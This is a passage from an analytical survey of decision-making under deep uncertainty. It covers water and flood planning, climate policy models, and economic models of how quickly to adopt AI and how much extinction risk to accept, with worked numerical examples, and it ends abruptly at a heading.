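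The analysts focused on two objectives. One was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. The other was for an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year to flow from the upper basin to the lower over any ten years. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) Using scenario discovery, they found that existing management put Lake Mead at risk if the river's long-run average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought in which the flow averaged less than 13 million. Both conditions had already occurred in the historical record.

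The analysts then tested four packages of measures, such as conservation, reuse of waste water and desalination. Each year a simulated manager checked the levels of the two main reservoirs and the previous five years of flow, and began the next measure on the list only if these fell below set thresholds. If the river's supply declined, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between 5.5 and 7.5 billion dollars a year by 2060. A package with more emphasis on the environment cost about 5 billion but protected the lake less well.

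In a follow-up study, Evan Bloom (2015) varied the thresholds. Existing management missed the objectives in 54 per cent of futures, while taking every measure regardless of conditions missed them in only 11 per cent. But taking every measure had high regret in wet futures because it built capacity that nobody needed, while existing management had high regret in dry ones. Plans that responded to conditions avoided both extremes, though they still built too little in some very dry futures.

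*New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges of the Coming 50 Years* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) reports that a few measures were consistently effective, including water conservation in cities and on farms and groundwater desalination. The states could begin these without first agreeing on a climate forecast. Bloom also found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30 per cent, none of the strategies was likely to be enough, and the region would need to consider more drastic changes such as water markets. Such a test can therefore show that the list of options is too short, which a rule for choosing among them cannot do.

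### Adaptive pathways

The simulated manager on the Colorado followed an adaptive plan. Such a plan specifies short-term actions, long-term options, signposts to watch, and triggers, which are the signpost values at which the plan changes. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which would ensure that emissions fall but keep the cuts from becoming too expensive.

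In 2013 the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed this into a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. For each action, planners work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting their objectives, and which other actions they could then switch to. They can often specify these conditions, such as a certain rise in sea level, without knowing when they will occur. Planners also check whether an action taken today would rule out any of the later ones.

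The UK Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* plan (2012) applies similar thinking to London's flood defences. The Thames Barrier has protected the city since the early 1980s, but the rising sea will eventually make it inadequate. The agency expected the sea to rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100, but could not rule out a rise of up to 2.7 metres. A new barrier might fail if designed for the smaller rise or waste a great deal of money if designed for the larger one.

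The agency therefore committed to maintaining and improving the existing defences for the first 25 years, which would be worthwhile however fast the sea rose, and asked local planners to keep land free for later works. It left open whether to improve the barrier or build another further downstream, and set up regular reviews of sea level, the condition of the defences and other indicators. In a 2023 update, it moved the deadline for this choice from 2050 to 2040 so that the chosen defences could be working by 2070.

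The deadline for committing to a response depends on how long the response takes. Suppose existing defences can cope with another metre of sea-level rise and replacing them takes 25 years. If the sea rises by 8 millimetres a year, it will rise 20 centimetres during the work, so planners must commit by the time it has risen 80 centimetres. If the rate increases to 20 millimetres a year, they must commit by 50 centimetres. Adaptive plans are therefore better suited to harms that develop slowly than to those that appear suddenly. The same limit applies to AI developers who use capability thresholds as triggers, since they need to detect a dangerous capability early enough to respond.

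Signposts can also take decades to show which future is unfolding. Bloom simulated a Colorado planner who in 2012 gives a 25 per cent chance to a severe decline in the river, 50 per cent to a milder decline and 25 per cent to everything else. The simulated river does decline severely, but by 2040 the planner has only ruled out the futures without a decline and is still not certain that the decline is severe. In one version of Bloom's plan, the region adds 2.1 million acre-feet of yearly supply or savings by 2030, and raises this to more than 3.6 million over the next decade if the evidence points to the severe case. Because planners would have to make that decision before they could be certain, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough.

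### Acting on climate change before learning

Some researchers have used climate models to study how much to do before the uncertainty is resolved. In 1992 James Hammitt, Robert Lempert and Michael Schlesinger compared a moderate start to cutting emissions with an aggressive one. Each start lasted ten years, after which society followed the cheapest path to a long-term limit on warming. The aggressive start was cheaper only if the limit turned out to be strict. How strict it had to be depended on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

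*Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) also models research into clean technology. An imaginary planner continually chooses how much carbon to emit, how much to invest in ordinary capital and how much to spend on that research.

Two sudden events can change the planner's situation. The first reveals how much damage further warming will do, by selecting one of 20 possible damage curves. This event becomes more likely as warming rises from 1.5 to 2.5 degrees, so the planner learns about severe damage only by letting the planet warm, a form of learning by doing. The second is a technological breakthrough that makes emissions unnecessary. Its chance in any year is proportional to the knowledge accumulated from past research. Spending on research is therefore like buying an option, except that it makes a breakthrough more likely without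 letting the planner choose when it comes.

The planner also worries that the model's probabilities are wrong. The economists represent this worry as a game against an opponent who can change the probabilities to the planner's disadvantage but pays a penalty that increases with the size of the change. If an event would change the planner's expected welfare from V to V′, the opponent multiplies its chance by

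exp(−(V′ − V)/ξ),

where ξ sets the size of the penalty. Good events therefore become less likely and bad ones more likely. The smaller ξ is, the more averse the planner is to model error. A planner with an infinite ξ trusts the model completely.

The economists varied both ξ and which parts of the model the planner distrusts. The table shows initial spending on clean research as a percentage of output.

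| What the planner distrusts | ξ = 0.1 (less averse) | ξ = 0.05 (more averse) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| How the climate responds to emissions | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| How much damage warming does | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| How productive ordinary investment is | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Whether and when research succeeds | 1.23 | 2.23 |
| All four | 1.44 | 3.34 |

Doubt about whether research will succeed has by far the largest effect and leads the planner to spend more on research. Emissions change much less, starting at 9.32 billion tonnes of carbon a year if the planner trusts the model and 8.48 billion if the planner is strongly averse to error in all four parts.

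A planner who doubts research spends more on it, although the doubt has two opposing effects. The planner expects to wait longer for a breakthrough, which makes research less attractive. In a simplified version with no news about damage, the median wait rises from about 33 years to 43 at the lower level of aversion and 66 at the higher one. But a breakthrough would also end the planner's exposure to uncertain climate damage, and ending it is worth more to someone who dislikes uncertainty.

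The second effect is stronger only up to a point. In the simplified version, research spending rises from 0.75 per cent of output to 2.88 per cent as ξ falls to 0.01, then drops to 1.55 per cent at 0.007. Hansen (2025) reported in an earlier talk, also called *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, that at a ξ of 0.005 the planner spends slightly less than one who trusts the model.

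In the full model, the best policy is to act substantially before learning and adjust afterwards. With ξ at 0.1, median research spending is 3.1 per cent of output just before the news about damage and 3.8 per cent just after. The news changes the range of spending more than the median. The middle 80 per cent of simulated cases lie between 2.7 and 3.6 per cent before the news and between 0.6 and 6.6 per cent after it, because the planner cuts research if the news is good and expands it if the news is bad. Median emissions fall by 10 to 12 per cent after the news, so the planner leaves part of the cut in emissions until then.

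Barnett and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrations of possible mechanisms, because they could not fully fit their simplified model to data. The result also depends on the breakthrough having no dangers of its own. A technology that might cause new kinds of harm could increase people's exposure to uncertainty, and aversion to model error would then be a reason to slow its arrival.

### What the results depend on

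In the running example, waiting was better than adopting now in 46 per cent of futures. If the analyst had considered chances of harm up to 15 per cent instead of 30, the figure would have been 12 per cent, although nothing about the technology would have changed. Counting futures treats them as equally likely, much as the principle of insufficient reason does, even if the analyst has refused to state any probabilities.

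Analysts can partly avoid this by reporting how likely a set of conditions would have to be before a different strategy became better. Marchau and colleagues include an early study by Lempert that did so for low-carbon technology. It compared a carbon tax alone with a tax plus a subsidy that would end once the technology had clearly succeeded or failed in the market. The tax alone was better if climate damage was small and firms could easily learn about new technologies from one another. Otherwise the combination was better. Readers could apply their own probabilities to these conditions.

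Robustness measures can also rank the same strategies differently. In the example, the largest regret from waiting is 20, when the chance of harm is zero, and the largest regret from adopting is 46, when the chance is 30 per cent and the test is perfect. Waiting is therefore the better choice under minimax regret. But adopting does better in 54 per cent of the futures, so an analyst who counts wins would recommend it. One who counts the futures with a regret of at most 20 would recommend waiting, which always meets that limit, while adopting meets it in 88 per cent. Marchau and colleagues accept that no measure is best in all circumstances, and recommend that the parties choose one when they frame the problem. This is sensible, but parties who can foresee which measure favours their side may not agree on one.

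Running a model more times cannot add a mechanism that its builders left out. Lempert's study of taxes and subsidies had 30 uncertain parameters and 1,611 futures. All the futures reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten, so fitting the past had done little to narrow the range. The analysis also examined only six of the 30 uncertain dimensions, and it assumed that later legislatures would keep the rules for changing the tax and ending the subsidy.

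This problem would be worse for a simulation of AI policy. An analyst could list possible actions, such as licences, staged releases and pauses, and measures of success, such as income and lives saved. How the actions affect those measures is much harder to specify, because there is no record of AI catastrophes against which to test a model of how one would happen. The analyst could still run several rival models to see which differences between them affect the choice of strategy. But the share of simulated futures that ended well would be very weak evidence about the chance of a good outcome.

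## Economic models of how fast to adopt AI

Since 2023, economists have used simple models to study how quickly a society should adopt a productive technology that might turn out to be harmful. Their answers range from decades of restraint to immediate adoption everywhere, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people find out whether the danger is real.

### When time alone reveals the danger

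In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024, first circulated in 2023), Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn by waiting. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one. The quality of the old technology, Q_O, grows at rate g_O, and the quality of the new one, Q_N, grows at a faster rate, g_N.

The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. In a disaster, every sector that uses the new technology does damage worth D times its output each year, where D varies between sectors. A planner would then want to switch all of them back, but each sector has a probability η of being unable to do so.

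Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate λ per year. As long as nothing happens, people become more optimistic, at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

If μ is 20 per cent and λ is 5 per cent, a quiet year lowers the probability by about 0.8 percentage points. The planner should use the new technology in a sector once

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)],

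where ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output from using the new technology this year. On the right, μλη is the chance that disaster strikes this year and the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is what that would cost, counting all future years: the output of the old technology that the sector can no longer return to, plus the damage that exceeds the new technology's own output. Sectors with the smallest D should adopt first.

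In their numerical example, the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, the discount rate is 4 per cent, and the two technologies start out equally good. D ranges from one to five, and half the sectors would be unable to switch back. The probability of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the economists also want to cover lesser misuses. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Their formula gives these paths for two growth rates of the new technology, provided that no disaster occurs:

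| Year | Probability of disaster | Sectors adopting, 2.6% growth | Sectors adopting, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts late and then speeds up. At the lower growth rate, no sector should adopt for about 18 years, but all of them should have adopted by year 43. Adoption speeds up because the probability of disaster, once it is small, halves about every 14 years, and each halving roughly doubles the maximum net damage at which a sector should still adopt.

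During those first 18 years, the probability of disaster falls from 20 to 9 per cent even though nobody is using the technology, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would come to light equally quickly whether every sector had adopted or none had. They defend this as a simplification, since people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. The assumption is reasonable for weaknesses that researchers can find by testing an AI system, but much less so for mass unemployment or the effect of disinformation on democracy, both among the harms they have in mind, because a technology has to be in use before it can cause job losses.

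The length of the wait also depends heavily on reversibility. If a tenth of sectors cannot switch back, instead of half, the same formula gives full adoption after about 22 years at the lower growth rate, even if people learn no faster.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

In the table, the faster-growing technology is slightly ahead at year 20 but far behind by year 40. It starts earlier because it soon becomes much better than the old technology. It then spreads more slowly, for two reasons.

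In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best level of adoption falls to zero as the technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate. One reason is that they assume a more capable technology does more damage when misused, so the damage in a sector that cannot switch back grows as fast as the technology improves. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, net damage that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 1/0.014, or about 71, if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and 1/0.002, or 500, if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The other reason is that most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them.

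This result depends on the model's assumptions. The 500 is so large because 3.8 per cent is very close to the discount rate, and because the model assumes that the damage can grow for ever and no one finds a remedy. If the discount rate is 5 per cent instead of 4, the order reverses, and the formula gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that faster growth must eventually call for less adoption than slower growth would, but in this variant every sector has already adopted by then.

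They also show that the result does not hold for sectors in which the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. In those sectors, faster growth is a reason to adopt more. But if nobody knows how large the damage would be, any chance that it is large makes it best to wait longer, even when the expected damage is small.

### What firms would do without regulation

Firms use the same rule as the planner but count only the damage they would bear themselves, so they adopt too soon. In one illustration, a firm's private damage is the square root of the damage to society, so a firm that would do damage of 4 counts only 2. Full adoption then takes about 31 years instead of 43 at the lower growth rate, and about 40 instead of 59 at the higher one.

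Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. These platforms would be among the first to adopt AI, although a planner would make them wait longest.

In principle, a regulator could correct both problems by taxing each sector for the expected harm that its firms ignore. A single tax rate across all sectors would slow adoption but leave its order unchanged. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors are free to adopt the technology and the others may not use it until a set date. They prove that some such policy is always better than no regulation. To design it, the regulator needs at least a rough idea of which sectors could do the most harm. Acemoglu and Lensman think the European Union's list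 of high-risk uses of AI shows that this is realistic.

### When only use reveals the danger

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) reverses the assumption that waiting brings information. In his model, people learn about a technology by using it, so they learn nothing if nobody adopts it.

The model has two periods. In each, a regulator chooses how widely society uses AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (everywhere). Full use brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The probability of harm is μ, and the second period counts for δ times as much as the first. If AI is harmful, the chance that people notice in the first period equals the extent of its use, so adopting it in 30 per cent of the economy gives a 30 per cent chance of discovering the harm.

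Suppose b is 1, d is 3 and δ is 0.9. A regulator who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI everywhere if μ were below b/d, which is one third, and nowhere otherwise.

Now suppose the regulator can learn from use and reverse the adoption. Full adoption in the first period settles the question, and the regulator continues only if AI is safe. The expected value is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

which is positive as long as μ is below

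(1 + δ)b/(d + δb) = 1.9/3.9, or about 0.49.

If the chance of harm is 40 per cent, for example, the regulator expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but to gain 0.54 in the second, so it is worth adopting AI everywhere to find out. (The draft of January 2024 prints a minus sign in the denominator of the threshold, which would raise it to 0.90. The plus sign follows from Gans's own expression for the expected value.)

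A small trial would be a poor compromise here. With a 40 per cent chance of harm, a trial in less than a quarter of the economy could not reassure the regulator enough to expand the trial, so it would lose money without affecting the later decision. Above that size, the trial's value rises steadily up to full adoption.

If adoption is irreversible, the regulator has to keep using AI wherever it has already spread, even after discovering the harm. Early use still teaches, but it also adds to the damage that nobody can undo. With a 30 per cent chance of harm, adopting AI in a fraction x of the economy has an expected value of

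0.09 + 0.64x − 0.54x²,

which is highest when x is about 0.59. Going ahead everywhere is worth 0.19, waiting a period is worth 0.09, and adopting in 59 per cent of the economy is worth about 0.28. In general, the best partial first step is

x = [b − μd + δμ(d − b)] / [2δμ(d − b)].

The draft has a misprint here too, in the numerator, which would give 77 per cent. The corrected formulas give the following first steps:

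| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, concludes that there is no reason to delay when harms show up only in real use. That holds if adoption is reversible. If adoption is irreversible and the chance of harm is 30 per cent, a regulator who would adopt AI everywhere without the prospect of learning now holds back from two fifths of the economy. Learning makes a pessimistic regulator more willing to adopt AI and an optimistic one more cautious. Gans's journal version (2025) makes the more measured claim that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, and that the case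 is stronger if adoption may be reversible.

Gans also models learning by waiting, which he calls lab learning. If adoption is reversible, lab learning does not affect the first step, because the regulator can adopt now and stop later if the laboratory finds a problem. If adoption is irreversible, lab learning can only be a reason to delay. With a 30 per cent chance of harm, the regulator should not adopt at all in the first period if laboratories have more than about a 19 per cent chance of detecting the harm by the end of that period. This change in how people learn lowers the best first step from 59 per cent to zero, with the same benefits, damage and irreversibility as before.

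### Which kind of learning applies to AI

Most technologies probably allow some learning from laboratory tests and some from real use. Suppose that laboratories have a 40 per cent chance of detecting the harm whatever the level of use, and that real use can reveal it independently. In the irreversible case with a 30 per cent chance of harm, the best initial level of use is about 32 per cent. It falls to zero if the laboratories' chance of detecting the harm rises to about 60 per cent. Better testing before release is therefore a reason for less early use if adoption is hard to undo.

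Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for products such as drugs and building materials, which behave in the laboratory much as they will in the world, but less well when the effects depend on how people respond. A test might show that AI discourages students by making their work harder to assess, but miss the new ways of learning that schools develop over several years. A social media algorithm might also pass a test because its damage appears only when millions of people use it.

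Acemoglu and Lensman also use schools as an example, to illustrate irreversibility. They argue that once language models are part of secondary education, it may be impossible to remove them even if they clearly harm learning. If both points are right, schools belong in the last column of the table, where a regulator should often begin with part of the system.

Limited testing with real users might reveal a lot while exposing society to little risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study such beta testing in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, the regulator decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a sandbox, then uses the results to decide whether to release it to the public or withdraw it. They find that this approach achieves the best outcome for society, while taxing developers for expected harm does not, because developers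 disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) similarly recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. This fits poorly with his own model, in which an experiment in 1 per cent of the economy has a 1 per cent chance of revealing harm. Small experiments make sense if they are much more informative than their size suggests. That may be true for faults that affect individual users, but probably not for harms that appear only when a technology is widely used.

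Gans also finds that preparing for harm can partly replace learning about it. If better cyber-security or social insurance lowers d, discovering that AI is harmful prevents less loss, so there is less reason to speed up adoption to gain information. In the reversible case with a 30 per cent chance of harm, reducing d from 3 to 2 halves the value of the information gained from full adoption, from 0.54 to 0.27. He also recommends paying for research into several different designs of AI, so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful.

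His argument for early use assumes that society survives the first period well enough to act on what it learns. That assumption would fail if a catastrophe killed everyone, so economists use different models for extinction.

### A regulator who knows less than the firm

In Gans's model, the regulator learns everything there is to learn, but in practice AI developers usually know more about their systems than officials do and have reasons not to share all of it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask what rule a regulator should set when it doesn't know what the firm will discover, how fast, or whether it can discover anything. Their regulator judges each rule by its worst result across all the ways the firm might learn, much as in maxmin expected utility. In their model, the firm learns only by developing the technology further, and nobody can reverse that development.

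Under the best rule, the firm pays a fixed fee to take part. It can then develop the technology without paying further tax, up to a quota it may not exceed.

To see why, suppose a technology is worth 100 to society if safe and −200 if harmful, as in the running example, and that the firm receives the whole gain but bears only 50 of the loss. Society should stop if the chance of harm is above one third, while the firm would stop only if it were above two thirds. So whenever the firm wants to stop, stopping is also best for society. The marginal tax is zero because the regulator should avoid taxes and subsidies that would interfere with the firm's response to bad news.

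When the chance of harm is between one third and two thirds, the firm is hopeful enough to continue, but a regulator who knew the same facts would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. The quota protects society here. Without one, for example under a tax that rises steadily with development, society's losses can be arbitrarily large. In the worst case, the firm learns nothing at first, and then the continued absence of bad news leaves it only just willing to go on. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is realistic for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, such as engineered pathogens or new financial products that might crash a market.

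The quota that provides this protection also stops a firm that has excellent evidence of safety. The regulator cannot tell a strongly optimistic firm from a weakly optimistic one, and no system of taxes can reliably separate them in the worst case. The remedy is for the regulator to learn too, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the best quota then changes with the regulator's own beliefs. This makes technical expertise in government valuable, because a regulator who learns nothing can never safely raise the quota.

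### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. The firm learns about the technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, and the two may interact. For example, a side effect may become visible only after many people have used a product for several years.

They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may have scaled the technology at each date. The cap depends on what the regulator has learned so far. Below it, the firm can do as it likes and pays nothing. The regulator sets the cap by working out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.

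Their first theorem is that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm may learn and however much it likes risk. If the firm knew nothing that the regulator didn't, the regulator could do no better than follow its own preferred path, so no rule can guarantee more than the value of that path. The harder part of the proof is showing that the speed limit never yields less than that value. The firm may go more slowly than the speed limit allows, because it has had bad news or wants to keep the option of stopping later. Since the firm likes risk more than society does, any delay that is worthwhile for the firm is also worthwhile for society.

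The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to the rule. Some other rules offer the same guarantee at the outset, but the regulator would later want to change them. For example, a rule might reward the firm for moving up towards the cap. Once the firm was partway there, the regulator would do better to remove the reward, so that the firm was freer to stop on bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then of all the rules with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to replace.

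These theorems rely on several assumptions:

- The technology is either beneficial or harmful. If it is beneficial, more of it is always better, and if it is harmful, more is always worse.
- Nobody can scale the technology back.
- The regulator and the firm start with the same probability of harm, and the firm always knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The firm prefers the same outcomes as society and differs only in having a greater appetite for risk. Mathematically, its payoff is an increasing, convex function of society's.
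- There is one firm, and the regulator can measure how far it has scaled the technology and enforce the cap perfectly.

The model covers a firm that loses when society loses, but not by enough to make it act in society's interest. Its assumption about the firm's preferences excludes some of the cases that matter most, such as a platform that profits from disinformation while society suffers. That platform would have no reason to slow down on discovering the harm.

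The guarantee is also limited to protecting the regulator against ignorance of what the firm knows and wants. To set the cap, the regulator still needs its own probability that the technology is harmful and a model of how it will learn about the harm. Under deep uncertainty, experts disagree about both. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them.

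Going slowly can also give people time to make a technology safer through new laws or safety research, an idea they find widespread among leading AI laboratories. If a harmful technology can become safe over time, but less easily at large scale, the best rule is still an adaptive speed limit, with a cap that accounts for this possibility.

In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems seemed premature with hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. The lack of harm is good evidence for this view if using the systems reveals harm quickly. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, however, three years without harm lower the probability of disaster only from 20 per cent to about 18.

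### Postponing the rules

Opponents of early regulation also use option value, but they treat the regulation as the irreversible step. In *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Rinehart (2025) compares a regulator to a firm deciding whether to invest. The regulator can pass a rule now or keep the power to do so later, when it is clearer what needs regulating. Rinehart warns that rushing to give companies certainty through badly designed state laws could leave people worse off than before.

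A small example shows when this is right. Suppose a permanent rule would cost society 20 and prevent a harm of 100 that has a 30 per cent chance of occurring. Passing it now costs 20 for certain, and never passing it has an expected cost of 30. If legislators wait a year, learn for certain whether the harm is real and pass the rule only if it is, the expected cost is

0.3 × (20 + h) = 6 + 0.3h,

where h is the part of the harm that occurs before the rule takes effect and that nobody can undo. Waiting is better than passing the rule now if h is below about 47. If the year teaches nothing, they will pass the rule anyway, and waiting merely adds the early harm.

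Postponing a rule usually means letting people use the technology in the meantime, so it amounts to learning by doing. The argument for postponing is therefore as strong as Gans's case for early adoption and has the same weakness, that some early harm may be permanent. Adopting a rule and postponing it can both cause permanent losses, as with the pollution policies that Pindyck studied.

In reply to critics, Rinehart argues that waiting does not leave AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents that relate to AI, as well as consumer protection law and powers to recall products. He also says that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". This holds only if detection comes early enough to prevent the catastrophe, since otherwise h is all of the harm.

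In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) finds that rules applied after harm appears, particularly legal liability, do better than advance restrictions in many situations. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) object that a firm cannot pay more than it owns, and that courts may establish the harm only in the far future. They find that penalties limited in these ways reduce the firm's excessive willingness to take risks but do not eliminate it.

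Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term, but argue that governments should meanwhile build the capacity to regulate much more advanced systems, on the assumption that these could arrive within about ten years. Bullock (2026) presents this as an alternative both to industry self-regulation and to precautionary rules that would restrict the most advanced models until developers proved them safe.

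Winter and Bullock's main reply to the case for postponement is that an option is worth little to someone who cannot use it in time. They warn that if governments start to build capacity only when the risks and benefits are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. In the example, suppose a well-prepared regulator can act quickly enough to limit h to 30, while an unprepared one takes so long that h reaches 90. Waiting then has an expected cost of 15 for the prepared regulator and 33 for the unprepared one. The unprepared regulator should therefore pass the rule now, at a cost of 20. Being prepared is worth up to 5, the difference between 20 and 15.

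## Economic models of catastrophe risk and the best time to launch

Nobody could learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone, so economists who model extinction mainly ask how large a risk of it people should accept for the benefits of AI, and how long they should wait for that risk to fall. Published answers to the first question range from less than 1 per cent to 97 per cent, mostly because modellers disagree about what a successful launch would bring and who would benefit.

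### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published the following year, uses a model simple enough to solve by hand. Every year that society uses advanced AI, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and humanity has a chance δ of dying out. Society chooses how many years to go on, then stops and keeps the standard of living it has reached. It should continue for as long as

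δ × v(c) < g,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, c. The left side is the expected loss from one more year of AI, and the right side is the extra growth. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about 250,000 dollars and consumption at about 40,000 dollars a person, so v(c) is now about 6.

Suppose AI raised growth to 10 per cent a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the left side is 6 per cent and society should use AI. If the risk is 2 per cent, the left side is 12 per cent and society should not use it at all. Jones made up both risks for illustration, so the useful finding is that a difference of one percentage point reverses the answer.

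At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, society should stop using AI once v(c) reaches 10. v(c) eventually gets that high because richer people get less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. How soon depends on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion from the savings problem. If γ is 1, society should use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but has a 33 per cent chance of killing everyone. If γ is 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk of extinction has been 4 per cent. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years.

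The answers differ so much because a γ above 1 limits how good consumption can make life. With γ at 2 and Jones's other figures, a year of unlimited consumption would be only a sixth better than a year of average American life today, a gain not worth a large risk of death. Poorer people are further from that limit. By the same formula, someone with half the average consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth, while someone with twice the average should accept less than 0.8 per cent.

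### When AI also saves lives

In Jones's second model, launching a powerful technology carries a one-off risk of catastrophe, called the transition risk. If humanity survives the launch, either growth rises permanently from 2 per cent a year to 10 per cent, or consumption becomes infinite at once. AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the largest transition risk that society should accept.

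| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate justifies far more risk than making everyone infinitely rich. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change people's chances of staying alive. Therefore, the ceiling on the value of consumption does not limit the value of longer lives.

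Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. In one of Jones's calculations, with γ at 3, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 2.6 per cent to 0.9 per cent, because extinction would destroy a future that counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 27 per cent to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too.

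The 91 per cent figure depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If medicine could halve the death rate within a century without AI, or if society could launch AI later at a lower risk, most of those future generations would have longer lives anyway. Jones says it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk any further, and that calculations like his apply at that point. He also notes that his model treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of extinction. People who think extinction is worse would accept less risk.

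The same values of life imply that people should pay a great deal to make AI safer. Jones values the life of a 40-year-old American at about 10 million dollars, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars a person, or two and a half years' consumption. In a 2025 paper, "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?", he compared AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. He concluded that in most of his scenarios the country should spend at least 1 per cent of its output each year on reducing the risk from AI, even if it gives no weight to future generations. The estimate depends on how much such spending would lower the risk, which is very uncertain.

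### Getting through a dangerous period faster

In Jones's first model, society is safe once it stops using AI, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a civilisation whose existing technology may already endanger it. They give two reasons why faster progress could make a catastrophe less likely overall, even if it raises the risk in the short run. First, the civilisation spends less time at each level of technology, including the dangerous ones. Second, richer societies are willing to give up more for safety, so the yearly risk may rise at first and then fall. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

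Suppose a civilisation has to pass through a stage that lasts a century and has an extinction risk of 0.5 per cent a year. Its chance of surviving the stage is about 61 per cent. If it progresses twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance rises to 78 per cent. But if the danger comes from each new discovery rather than from the time spent in the stage, the faster pace also doubles the yearly risk, and the chance stays at 61 per cent.

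Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that acceleration typically raises the total risk only if policy fails badly enough or if the acceleration adds enough danger of its own. Their result applies to acceleration that affects all sectors equally, so it offers little reassurance to people who fear that AI capabilities will speed up while safety research does not.

### Bostrom's surgical patient

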